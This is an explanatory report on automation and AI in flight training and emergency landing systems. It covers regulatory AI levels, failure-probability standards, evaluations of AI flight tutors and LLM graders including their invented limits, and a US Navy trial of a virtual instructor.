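# AI flight instruction and emergency automation: safety evidence, human override and accountability

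## What parts of flying and flight training are being automated?

Flight automation is the use of machines and software to do work that pilots would otherwise do with their hands or judgement. Autopilots have held aircraft on course for decades, and many airliners can land themselves while the crew supervises. More recently, software has begun to explain flying to students, score their manoeuvres and review their flights. Some aircraft also now have systems that can take over and land if the pilot is unable to fly. This report often refers to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certify aircraft designs and shape the rules for flight schools and pilots.

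### From the first lesson to the airline cockpit

A student pilot starts in a small aeroplane with a flight instructor in the next seat. The instructor demonstrates each manoeuvre, takes the controls when the student gets into trouble, and decides when the student may fly alone. That last decision is a sign-off, in which a licensed instructor or examiner formally certifies that a pilot is ready or competent. The instructor is normally also the pilot in command during lessons, meaning the person with legal responsibility and final authority for the flight. The student takes over that role on the first solo flight.

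To get a licence, the student must then pass a flight test with an examiner acting on behalf of the aviation authority. In Europe, a training organisation must also have the authority's approval or, for the more basic licences, declare its activities to the authority. In the United States, a student can also learn from an independent instructor outside any approved school. Simulator time counts towards a licence only if the authority has qualified the device for that purpose.

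A pilot who wants an airline job goes on to instrument flying, a commercial licence and a course on one type of airliner. The course takes place mostly in a simulator and ends with a test by another examiner. The new recruit joins as first officer. Both pilots fly the aeroplane, but the captain is the pilot in command. Software can help at every stage, but at present only licensed people can sign off a pilot or act as pilot in command.

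### Teaching, advising and controlling

An AI instructor is software that uses AI to explain, demonstrate, assess or debrief flying, with or without a human instructor present. The regulator EASA already includes flight crew training in its AI plans, as the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez points out in Halldale's trade press article *Navigating the Runway*.

Advisory software helps during a flight, for example by warning of another aircraft or suggesting a radio frequency, but leaves the flying to the pilot. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits, some already on sale to owners of small aircraft. One is Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect collision hazards. Another company, Merlin, proposes a virtual safety pilot now and autonomous flight later, so a product that starts by advising the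 pilot may be intended to fly the aircraft eventually.

Some software controls the aircraft directly by operating its control surfaces and engines. Examples include conventional autopilots, automatic landing systems, and the emergency landing systems that a later section describes.

The three uses carry different risks because their errors affect the aircraft in different ways. A faulty control command acts on the aircraft at once, whereas a pilot may reject bad advice before it has any effect. An error in a lesson can go unnoticed for years, until the pilot meets the situation it concerns, and by then an investigator may struggle to trace it back to the software.

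### Written rules and learned behaviour

Rule-based automation is software whose behaviour engineers write out in advance. A conventional autopilot compares the altitude the pilot selected with the altitude the instruments measure, then converts the difference into a movement of the controls using an equation that somebody chose and can explain. A learned component learns its behaviour from data. To train a neural network to recognise runways, engineers show it many images of runways and adjust its internal numbers until its answers are good enough, without writing down what a runway looks like.

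The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains why this difference is large for a regulator. In ordinary engineering, the designer starts from what the aircraft must do, derives requirements for each system and then for each part, and can justify every step by the one above it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights. There may be thousands of them, used in simple arithmetic, and no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

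The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained before it enters service and then stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates. A fixed system can be approved once and again at each update, but a system that keeps adapting has no stable version to approve and may adapt for the worse. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. EASA's detailed guidance from March 2024, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, likewise covers only models that stay frozen once approved.

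Most certified automation now in service is rule-based, judging by how late approval of anything else began. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA had a framework that would let it certify a first AI assistant for a human operator in 2025. Also in 2024, the FAA wrote that industry still lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The distinction between rule-based and other automation is not always clear, though. Airliners have long carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS, whose designers worked from scenarios. According to the FAA, the standards for its successor, ACAS X, use weighted risk models that came out of machine learning.

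You can't reliably tell whether a system contains AI in the modern sense from how much it controls. An older automatic landing system flies an airliner down to the runway using fixed rules, while a program that only suggests a radio frequency, and controls nothing, may contain a neural network.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how work is divided between machine and human. EASA (2026) sets out four levels, 0 to 3, and the 2024 Concept Paper subdivides levels 1 to 3. The subdivisions draw on Parasuraman and colleagues (2000), who divided a task into four steps. In a landing, for example, a system could take in the view ahead, work out that the aircraft is off the centreline, choose to abandon the approach, and apply power to climb away. The level is higher when the software carries out later steps and when a human has less ability to intervene.

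| Level | Who decides | Who can intervene | Flying example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | People; the software has no link to a decision | There is no automatic action to stop | Software that sorts recorded flight data after landing |
| 1: assistance | The pilot | The pilot, who also carries out the chosen action | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
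| 2A: cooperation | The pilot, or the system under the pilot's direction | The pilot, at any time | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B: collaboration | The pilot and the system share decisions | The pilot, at any time | A "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system | A human supervisor, when an alert calls for it | One operator watching a fleet of drones, who can end a single drone's flight |
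| 3B: unsupervised automation | The system | Nobody | A drone flight with no supervisor |

The examples at Levels 0 and 3B are illustrations that fit EASA's wording; the others come from the Concept Paper.

The biggest change comes at Level 3, where the system has full authority to decide and act. At Level 2, the pilot can still intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. EASA acknowledges that Level 3 will require new thinking about who is accountable. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance for Level 3 that covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

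The scheme grades only systems that contain machine learning, so a conventional automatic landing system has no AI level, however much it does. A system that performs several functions permanently takes the highest level that any of them reaches, even if it mostly operates at a lower one. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level. The level describes the system's authority rather than its danger, and a separate assessment covers what happens if the system fails.

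The two regulators also disagree about how to describe AI. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and gives as an example a virtual co-pilot that would talk with the pilot and redistribute tasks during the flight. The FAA says AI cannot be a copilot, though it can perform autopilot functions. It worries that a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague will expect it to fail as a colleague does, when its malfunctions are notably different, and that everyone else will lose sight of who is responsible. The FAA argues that as tasks move from pilot to machine, responsibility moves to the system's designer, never to the AI. The FAA's position is safer, because a friendly voice doesn't help the pilot recognize the conditions in which the software stops working.

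### Two directions of control

Human override means that a person stops, corrects or replaces what an automatic system is doing. A captain overrides the system by abandoning an automatic landing and climbing away, and a drone operator does so by ending a flight.

In an emergency takeover, control passes from the pilot to an automatic system because the pilot is absent, incapacitated or about to crash. If the pilot is unconscious, there is no competing judgement in the cockpit, and the system only has to do better than an aircraft with no one flying it. But a pilot who is about to hit the ground may be awake and convinced that nothing is wrong, so the system has to judge both the pilot and the terrain correctly.

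EASA's levels fit human override much better than emergency takeover. They measure how far a person can intervene in a machine's operation, with no separate measure for when a machine may take over from a person. As the scale is worded, a learned system able to land an aircraft with nobody fit to supervise would be at Level 3 for its entire service life, even if it never had to act. A rule-based system doing the same job would have no level. A single event can involve both takeover and override, because a healthy pilot needs to quickly override a takeover system that activates by mistake.

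### How aviation grades failures

Regulators accept that equipment can fail, and they limit how often each failure may happen according to how severe its effects would be. They set these limits for each "failure condition", which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current guidance on system safety in large aeroplanes, defines by the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, allowing for the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. These circumstances matter because an autopilot disconnection that is a nuisance in the cruise may be deadly just above the runway in fog.

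Failure conditions on large aeroplanes fall into five classes of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. More severe failures must be rarer. Hazardous failure conditions must be "extremely remote" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". In Europe, according to the training company Sassofia (2024), an extremely remote condition should not occur in the life of any one aeroplane but may occur a few times across all aeroplanes of its type, and an extremely improbable condition should not occur in the operational life of the whole type.

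Engineers put numbers on this with an average:

*average probability per flight hour = expected occurrences in the life of all aeroplanes of the type ÷ total flight hours of all those aeroplanes*

For a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft the limit is one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness shows where the figure comes from. Start with the aim that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assume that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Share the allowance equally among them:

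*10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour*

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 60,000 hours, would accumulate 60 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected 0.06 times in that time, which is what "extremely improbable" means in practice. A hundred such conditions would together be expected six times. The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and it depends on the rough assumption that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, all at the limit, would miss the overall aim by a factor of ten.

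The numbers also do not apply directly to software. Hardware has a failure rate because it wears out and breaks at random, while software fails because it contains mistakes. As EASA explains, safety assessments do not usually give a program a failure rate of its own. Instead, they require more rigorous development and checking the worse the consequences of a mistake would be, on a scale of design assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. Those methods suit written rules, and a later section discusses how anyone could show that a learned component is equally safe. For now, EASA's 2024 guidance rules out learned components at levels A and B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures.

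Small aircraft face less demanding requirements. According to a summary by Lectromec, an engineering company, the ASTM F3309 standard uses the same probability terms, up to "extremely improbable" for a catastrophic failure, but requires less analysis of less severe failures. For a minor failure condition, the manufacturer need only review the design and installation. The FAA goes further for aircraft that carry nobody, suggesting that level D may be enough in a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The FAA defends this as a "safety continuum", in which society expects the most of scheduled passenger flights and accepts more risk in experimental aircraft and drones, so people can gain experience with new technology there first. This reasoning is sound as long as nobody treats a good record in light aircraft or drones as proof that a technology is safe for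 an airliner.

### Why the override depends on the training

Much of this structure depends on the pilot. An automatic landing system stays at Level 2 because the pilot can abandon the landing. To do that, the pilot must notice within seconds that the approach has gone wrong, know which control restores manual flight, and then fly the climb. A pilot who has never practised this may use the control too late.

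EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, which includes training, alerting, override and recovery. The FAA has likewise concluded from long experience with complex automation that pilots need a solid understanding of its modes, normal operation and malfunctions. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, a company applying for approval must state what training and skills it assumes its users have. A human override protects the people on board only if users do have that training and those skills. That depends on flight schools, where an AI instructor may now be doing some of the teaching.

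## How does an AI system teach someone to fly?

To teach flying, software needs a record of what the student did, a standard to compare it with, and a way to tell the student about the difference. A flight simulator can supply the record because it already calculates every speed, angle and control position. The standard is harder to get, and AI instructors differ mainly in where they get it from. Engineers can write it by hand, copy it from an expert pilot's flying, or have a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) look it up in the aircraft's manuals. Products that debrief students after real flights compare cockpit sound, instrument readings and the aircraft's position with the flight school's own syllabus.

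### Rules written by hand

The oldest design is rule-based. Engineers and experienced pilots break a manoeuvre into stages, choose the measurements that matter in each stage, and set limits for each measurement. In a steep turn, for example, the student banks the aeroplane to about 45 degrees and flies a circle without gaining or losing height. A simple program could split the turn into rolling in, holding the bank and rolling out, and move to the next stage when the bank angle passes a set value. Programmers call this structure a finite state machine. While the student holds the bank, the program could deduct a mark for each second spent more than 100 feet from the starting altitude. A student who sinks 150 feet would then get a lower score and a prewritten comment about raising the nose.

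Identifying the student's stage of flight also takes work. For *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 708 segments of real flights in two types of small aeroplane and divided each circuit of the airfield into nine phases, using the rate of turn, roll angle and vertical speed. Nearly half the data had no phase labels, so the team combined rules with a learned method and had experts check the result.

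Scoring rules are useful for teaching because the same flight always gets the same score, and an instructor who disagrees with a mark can find the line of code that produced it.

The drawback of such tutors is the labour needed to build them. In *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models*, Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues (2025) explain that this has kept them small after years of use. The pilots don't know the simulator's code and the engineers don't know enough about flying, so they have to consult each other several times over each manoeuvre. They then need variations for each aircraft, weather condition, fault and type of airspace. For illustration, 10 aircraft, 20 manoeuvres and 5 sets of conditions would make 1,000 combinations to write and check.

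### Copying an expert pilot

Guevarra, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, tried teaching an AI tutor with recordings of expert flying instead of written rules. To their knowledge, nobody had used an AI tutor to train human pilots before. They chose the most basic exercise, flying straight and level on a given heading, and had experts fly it 25 times for 30 seconds each in the simulator X-Plane, which gave the AI a total of twelve and a half minutes of flying to learn from. The target heading changed each time, by up to 30 degrees either side of the starting one.

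They trained a neural network on these recordings by behaviour cloning, which means adjusting the network until it makes the same control movements as the expert in the same situations. Training reduces this total:

*L(θ) = Σ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − π_e(sᵢ)‖²*

Here *sᵢ* is one recorded situation, *π_e(sᵢ)* is what the expert did with the controls, *π_θ(sᵢ)* is what the network would do, and *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers. Squaring the difference makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones.

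A network that can fly still needs a way to identify and correct a student's errors before it can teach. The team recorded students flying badly, asked pilots to write critiques, and found two main kinds of error: letting altitude and airspeed wander, and overshooting the target heading. The system treats a pitch input that differs from the network's by more than a threshold *D₁* as the first kind of error, and a roll input that differs by more than *D₂* as the second. In either case, a black square appears on the screen with two lines in it, one for the student and one for the network, and the student tries to bring them together.

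This method measures agreement with one way of moving the controls, so a student who corrects more gently than the expert may set off the warning despite reaching the right heading a few seconds later. The recordings also show good pilots flying well, so the network has few examples of how to recover from a bad situation, which is when a beginner most needs advice. A person still has to choose *D₁* and *D₂*, so some hand-written rules remain. Guevarra and colleagues left studying the effect on students to future work.

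In later work, software learned by practice instead of pure copying. For *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cilan, Demir and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace trained software to fly loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half-loop followed by a half-roll) in simulation, as examples for a jet-trainer course. They used a single test-pilot recording of each manoeuvre to set targets for roll, flight-path angle, heading and speed that changed as the manoeuvre progressed. The software practised each manoeuvre repeatedly from different starting headings. It gained reward for staying close to the targets and lost reward for jerking the controls.

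The team also drew some targets by hand, because even a test pilot's loop contains small wobbles that a faithful copy would reproduce. They report that the result matches the quality of a professional pilot's flying, but this is the manufacturer's own judgement. The system can show a student a clean loop, but someone still has to explain why the student's loop went wrong.

### Language models that read the manual

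Using a language model could avoid both the rule-writing and the recording. The standards for flying a Cessna already exist in print, so a model that can read them could, in principle, give instruction on a new aircraft as soon as somebody uploads its handbook. Sullivan and colleagues at the defence company Lockheed Martin built a prototype to try this and presented it in 2025 at I/ITSEC, a military training conference.

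The system draws on Cessna's manual for the 172S and six FAA publications, including the handbook on flying technique and the standards for the private pilot test. The software splits documents like these into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the language model relevant text to work from, so the model relies less on what it learned in training.

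The student flies one manoeuvre in the simulator Prepar3D, which records over 600 variables about 30 times a second. Someone then types in the aircraft and manoeuvre, such as "Cessna 172 Landing". Three agents, each a language model with its own instructions, handle the rest with help from an ordinary program:

1. The RAG Selection Agent chooses which documents apply.
2. The Scenario Analysis Agent uses the retrieved text to choose which columns of flight data matter.
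3. A conventional program extracts those columns, converts the units and keeps one reading every two seconds, because the full recording would be too long for the model.
4. The Grading Agent gives a lower limit and an upper limit for each variable, and states whether the student stayed between them.

The prototype can miss a hard bounce on the runway because it can be over in less than two seconds. It also ignores wind, so a student who correctly lowers a wing into a crosswind looks the same in the data as one who can't keep the wings level.

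To test the system, the team flew a 91-second take-off and a 201-second landing in a simulated Cessna 172. Each version of the system graded each manoeuvre 70 times, for 140 runs per version, and a script marked the answers against a prepared key. These appear to be repeated gradings of the same two flights. If so, the averages are a good guide to how the system handles those two flights, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a hundred different students.

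| Language model | How it received the flight data | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | One list per variable | 70.52% | 20 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One list per variable | 64.80% | 30 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron | One list per variable | 69.97% | 18 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One list per variable | 71.16% | 38 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One list per variable, with maximums, averages and so on already calculated | 70.99% | 32 seconds |
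| Llama 3.3 70B | One record per moment | 70.23% | 42 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One variable at a time, in separate requests | 67.17% | 55 seconds |

The best score was 71.16%. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that newer models do better and that the system will improve as models do, but their results support this only weakly, since Mixtral, the oldest of the four models, scored within a point of the best. They also call the effect of the data format significant, although it changed the score by less than one point. Grading each variable separately lowered the score more, probably because vertical speed is hard to interpret without altitude.

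### What a score of 71% contains

The score is hard to interpret without the marking scheme. Choosing the right document earns 15 points. Each relevant variable is then worth 4 points: one for selecting it, one for a lower limit within 10% of the correct figure, one for an upper limit within 10%, and one for correctly judging whether the student stayed inside. For *n* variables:

*total points = 15 + 4n*

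*share available before any flying is judged = (15 + n) ÷ (15 + 4n)*

Sullivan and colleagues use 15 variables as an example elsewhere in the paper. With that many, the total is 75 points, and the right document and columns earn 30 of them, or 40%. If the system earns all 30 and scores 71% overall, or about 53 points, then it earns about 23 of the 45 points for limits and judgements, or about 52%. With only 5 variables, the share of points for the right document and columns, which are available before any flying is judged, would rise to 57%.

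The true figure could be higher than 52%, because the system may have lost some marks on documents and columns, and the paper doesn't break the score down. But the marks for reading the right page are the easy ones, and the other marks cover what a student needs from an instructor. Even there, random guessing would get the yes-or-no judgement right half the time.

The answer key's description of the landing lists unused spoilers among the student's mistakes, but a Cessna 172 doesn't have spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing to reduce lift. Someone also has to prepare a key for each flight used as a test, which brings back a job that the language model was supposed to remove. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far they can scale the testing.

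### False and invented feedback

The prototype made three kinds of error, the most serious of which was inventing a standard. In one case, the documents gave an expected speed of 0 to 120 knots, but the system told the student the range was 0 to 65 knots, and the figure 65 appeared nowhere in the retrieved data. With that limit, the system would still have judged 60 knots correctly, but it would have told a student flying at 80 knots that an acceptable speed was too fast.

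It also confused positive and negative numbers. When a document called for a descent of about 7.5 feet per second, the system often looked for a student's vertical speed of +7.5, which is a climb, instead of −7.5. Finally, it got simple comparisons wrong, such as whether a number lay inside a range.

The team expected that calculating the maximums and averages in advance would fix the arithmetic errors, and was surprised when it barely helped. Their published example may help explain why. It lists speeds of 94, 100, 111, 111 and 108 knots but gives the maximum as 108. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the program worked that way, it gave the grader false figures.

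Arithmetic errors are the easiest to fix. Conventional code can compare two numbers reliably, and Sullivan and colleagues plan to let the agents use such tools. Invented limits are harder to fix because the student has no reason to doubt them. An experienced pilot would know that a 65-knot limit for a Cessna is wrong, but a beginner relies on the software to learn the limit.

### Do newer models do better?

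The four language models in the Lockheed experiment date from 2024, so they are old by late 2026. None of the newer aviation tests repeats the experiment, but several cover parts of the job.

*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and procedures. Llama 3.3 70B, Lockheed's best performer, scored 74.7%, Nemotron scored 76.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest at 82.7%. A small, informal quiz of aviation professionals at a conference suggested that experts score about 95%. Switching from Llama to GPT-5.5 therefore adds eight points but still leaves a gap of about 12 points to that estimate. The test covers only book knowledge, and half the questions concern airport ground operations, so only some of it is relevant to a student pilot. The models did worst on American regulations, though the researchers found errors in their own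 answer key for that category.

Emergency procedures are closer to an instructor's work. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated cockpit on engine failures, fires and electrical faults in a Cessna 172S and a twin-engined Piper. Each model attempted each of the 73 tasks three times. A run counted as a success only if the model completed every required step without breaking a safety rule. GPT-5.6 did best, with a success rate of 72.6%, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks.

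The models had no access to the aircraft's handbook, so the results show what happens when retrieval fails and a model relies on general knowledge, not how a tutor with good retrieval would perform. In one run, a model restoring electrical power after a fire left the standby battery off, saying this was part of the fire procedure. The explanation is sensible, but the handbook requires something else. Yuan and colleagues found that several models made the same plausible mistakes. GPT-5.6 succeeded 40% of the time on the groups of tasks where such mistakes clustered, compared with 80% on a comparison set.

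This matters more for teaching than the overall score does. A student will notice when a tutor gives a silly reason, but may learn the wrong action if the tutor gives a good reason for it. The invented 65 knots is an error of this kind. The number does appear in the Cessna 172S handbook, as the speed to hold with flaps extended if the engine fails just after take-off, so a student who looked it up might feel reassured.

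Language models also remain weak at predicting numbers. Wu and colleagues asked 41 of them to predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent flight data. In a closer comparison, specialised forecasting programs made smaller errors than the language models, and the gap was widest in the climb and the approach, when speed, height and configuration change together. The models in that study are no longer new. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026) used the same flight data and checked compliance with safety limits using fixed rules. It found that good predictions and compliance with those limits don't reliably go together.

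For now, conventional code should measure the flight and compare it with limits that a person has checked, and the language model should explain the result. This brings back some of the work of writing rules, but it limits the model to the part of the job where an error is least likely to set a false standard.

### Teaching while the student flies

Advice during a turn has to be ready sooner than a debrief, which can take 38 seconds to prepare, and a busy student has to be able to use it. One solution is to keep the advice very short. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coach that taught people to steer racing drones in a simulator. The coach compared the learner's control movements with an expert program's, much as Guevarra's tutor did. When the two differed too much, it played a recorded phrase such as "yaw slightly left",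 then waited at least five seconds before playing another so that the learner had time to act.

In *Hand by Hand*, Xiang, Lei and colleagues (2025) described FlightAxis, a system that used a language model to guide the student's arm. It took readings from Microsoft Flight Simulator every second, retrieved guidance from flight manuals and used GPT-4o to work out a correction. A voice named the instrument to look at, while electrodes on the forearm made the muscles contract in the direction the stick should go. The current was weak enough for the student to resist.

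In a test across four manoeuvres, including a steep turn and a landing without engine power, 93.2% of the system's outputs were judged correct, with a slightly lower rate in abnormal conditions. Because the system processed every second of flight separately, an error rate of about 7% would mean roughly four wrong outputs a minute. The responses also came several seconds late. Xiang and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for exercises that aren't urgent, but accept that quicker manoeuvres would need a different arrangement.

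Fly With AI Pro, sold by Predictive Dynamics, gives students live instruction on a home flight simulator and covers the manoeuvres in the private pilot syllabus. According to Niles, in *Sim Software Uses AI Flight Instructor*, a student can ask in the middle of a turn whether to use more rudder and get an answer based on what the simulated aircraft is doing. The program records successes and failures, and tests the student after the lessons. A student who gets stuck can talk to a human instructor by video call. The company promotes the product as being like "a really excellent flight instructor sliding a chair up to your simulator".

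### Debriefing a real flight

A real aeroplane is harder to observe than a simulator, whose software already holds the full state of the simulated flight. Debriefing tools therefore combine several incomplete records. Avionics data show what the aircraft did, cockpit audio records what people said, and ADS-B, the signal an aircraft uses to broadcast its position, shows where it was and what other traffic was nearby.

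Suppose the nose drops during a student's approach and comes back up two seconds later. From the avionics data alone, it would look as if the student had recovered well. But if the instructor can be heard calling "my controls" in between, the instructor made the recovery. The position data show that it happened half a mile from the runway. Software that lines up all three records by time can include the moment in the debrief with the right explanation.

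Speech needs its own scoring standard. *ASTRA* (2026), a training simulator for air traffic controllers, checks whether a trainee's radio calls use standard wording and whether the instructions make sense given where the aircraft are. Separate checks would also suit student pilots, since a student can read back a clearance word for word and then turn the wrong way.

The best-documented commercial product of this type comes from Navi AI (2026), a San Francisco company founded in 2024. Its language model combines cockpit audio and aircraft data with weather, traffic and training materials, and matches the result to the school's syllabus for that lesson. The student and instructor get a report on the flight from engine start to shutdown, and the student can ask questions of an assistant that cites regulations and the school's procedures. The company says that it trained the system on more than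 100,000 real flight hours and that each report conveys 40 to 50 key insights.

Neither figure measures accuracy. If one insight in twenty were wrong, a typical report would contain two false ones, and the student would have to guess which. A large number of flight hours doesn't provide a standard for judging the flying either. Sullivan and colleagues describe an attempt to find manoeuvres in flight data from Pilot Training Next, a US Air Force programme. The recordings did not include any information about how expert the pilot was or whether a manoeuvre had gone well. The researchers made some progress in cleaning the data but did not report any progress in grading the flying.

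Flight schools have begun to adopt these products anyway. AVweb's *NAVI AI Launches Pilot Training Platform* reports that Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University is starting to use Navi, which a professor there praised for combining avionics, audio and ADS-B data. AVweb's *Sling Pilot Academy Announces Rollout of Flight Training AI* says the Californian school plans to use it for ground lessons, flight analysis and debriefs. The same article mentions US Aviation Academy in Texas, whose AI system mostly teaches ground knowledge, and Hilo Aviation in Arizona, which has also announced tools for scheduling and test preparation. The term "AI in flight training" therefore covers products ranging from quizzes to second-by-second reviews of landings.

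Military plans are at an earlier stage. The US Department of War is paying Navi AI to adapt its technology for the Air Force. Shephard Media's *How the US Air Force plans to use artificial intelligence* reports that the service wants AI to help students progress according to proficiency instead of in the same fixed sequence. These plans are not yet evidence of how well the training works.

### What the software decides and what it misses

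None of these tools can give a sign-off, but they differ considerably in how much they determine before an instructor gets involved.

| Tool | What it can do without an instructor | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Guevarra's imitation tutor | Decide that a control input is wrong and display a correction | Setting the thresholds and teaching everything beyond one exercise |
| Lockheed's prototype | Choose the standard for a manoeuvre and grade the student against it | Checking whether the standard and the grade are right |
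| Fly With AI Pro | Teach, correct, answer questions and test | A video call, if the student wants one |
| Navi's debrief | Pick out the important moments, explain them and answer questions | Every training decision, according to the company |
| Simvidence | Mark moments in a simulator session for review | Interpreting those moments and grading the pilot |
| Astrom's GUN Model | Suggest grades and a plan for improvement | Reviewing, changing and confirming the grades |

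The last two products are for professional training. In the GUN Model, instructors record what they observed, and AI helps connect those observations to the skills that the pilot must show. Halldale's *EATS News* reports that the system keeps both the original suggestion and the instructor's changes. A school could use these records to see how often its instructors disagree with the software. If an instructor accepts every suggestion, the suggestions may all be good, or the instructor may have stopped reading them.

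Some schools set their own limits on AI. Pilot Rise's *AI Should Assist People, Not Replace Them* (2026) describes a Texas school's policy of using AI to support staff learning, record review and flight planning while leaving instruction to humans.

A tool that makes fewer decisions is also less likely to go wrong because of information it lacks. The Lockheed prototype receives aircraft data and control movements, but it cannot observe the student. Two students might both fly through the runway centreline, one after misjudging the wind and the other after freezing in fear as the ground came up. Their flight data could be identical, and the software would then give them the same advice. A human instructor would notice the frightened student's silence or grip on the controls, and might stop the lesson and climb away for a few minutes.

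Audio helps only if the student speaks. A chat assistant has a similar limit, since a student has to recognise her confusion before she can ask about it. Students who have misunderstood something often feel sure they're right, so they won't type a question.

Simvidence, which a simulator group and a training-technology company are developing together, analyses facial movement, tone of voice, gaze and head movement for departures from the individual pilot's normal behaviour. If a pilot stares at one instrument after an alarm, the system marks the moment so that the instructor can replay it, but it doesn't conclude that the pilot was stressed or overloaded. In Halldale's *AI Makes the Invisible More Visible in Simulator Training*, the developer Krisztian Makai says that his company doesn't want to offer "mind reading", and that the instructor has context from the briefing that no recording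 of the session contains. That restraint is right, because a fixed stare may mean panic or concentration, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the pilot.

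## Do pilots learn from AI systems, and do they keep the skill to take over?

Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee learning, and a student who improves in a simulator may fly no better in an aeroplane. Transfer of training is how far practice in a simulator or with software improves performance in the real aircraft. Pilots can also lose an ability through lack of practice. This skill fade matters most to an airline pilot who has supervised automation for years and suddenly has to fly by hand.

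### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

*ratio = (aircraft hours needed without the simulator − aircraft hours needed after simulator practice) ÷ simulator hours*

Suppose students normally need 50 hours in the aircraft to reach a set standard. A second group spends 10 hours in a simulator first and reaches the same standard after 42 hours in the aircraft:

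*(50 − 42) ÷ 10 = 0.8*

Each simulator hour has replaced 48 minutes of flying. The school saves money if the flying replaced would have cost more than the simulator time. If a simulator costs $60 an hour and an aircraft costs $200, for example, the school breaks even when each simulator hour replaces 18 minutes of flying.

The ratio usually falls as simulator hours add up. If another 10 simulator hours cut the flying only from 42 hours to 40, their ratio would be 0.2, which is below break-even. The average over all 20 hours would still be 0.5, so a school that looked only at the average would keep paying for simulator time that costs more than it saves.

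With an AI instructor, the ratio combines the effects of the simulator and the teaching. If 10 hours of unaided simulator practice save 6 hours of flying and 10 hours with the AI instructor save 8, the instructor accounts for 2 of those 8 hours. Comparing its students only with people who had no simulator would attribute all 8 to the instructor.

A fair trial therefore needs a group that practises for the same time on the same simulator without the AI, and ideally another group with a human instructor. Researchers should assign students at random and test them in a real aircraft with the software off, using examiners who don't know which group each student was in. They should count dropouts, record the instructor hours each group used, and test everyone again months later, including on a failure that nobody has practised.

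### The US Navy's trial of a virtual instructor

The US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Training Systems Division (NAWCTSD) came fairly close to this design when it tested a virtual instructor called VIPER on student pilots in Texas who were learning to fly the T-6B, a propeller-driven trainer. VIPER demonstrates a manoeuvre in a virtual reality (VR) headset, tracks the student's attempt, and reports how far each value was above or below the ideal. Its developers based it on models of how expert instructors work. The researchers called it an "adaptive virtual instructor" to avoid an argument about whether it was really AI. The test is weak evidence about tutors built on language models.

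The study compared four groups using the grades human instructors gave them in real flights. The researchers asked two groups to complete 18 hours of set VR exercises in their free time, one group with VIPER and one without, and took the other two groups from past records. A grade of 1 means the student exactly met the minimum standard.

| Group | Students | VR practice | Average grade, all flights | Visual flights | Instrument flights |
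|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before VR arrived | 836 | None | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Free VR | 3,014 | Optional, without guidance | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Assigned VR | 64 | 18 hours of set exercises | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| VIPER | 52 | 18 hours of the same exercises with VIPER | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

On average, VIPER students scored 23% above the minimum total marks for a flight, while students who did the same exercises without a tutor scored 18% above it. The difference was statistically significant for all flights combined and for visual flights, but not for instrument flights, for which only 36 VIPER students had grades.

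VIPER's benefit looks larger in the overall grade than on individual flights. Adding VIPER raised the overall grade by 0.60 standard deviations, while assigning the exercises raised it by 0.33. But when the researchers compared the 33 flights one at a time, using a stricter test to limit false positives, VIPER students did significantly better than the assigned-VR group on only one. Assigned practice beat free practice on 42% of flights, but that comparison could detect much smaller differences because it had 3,014 students on one side.

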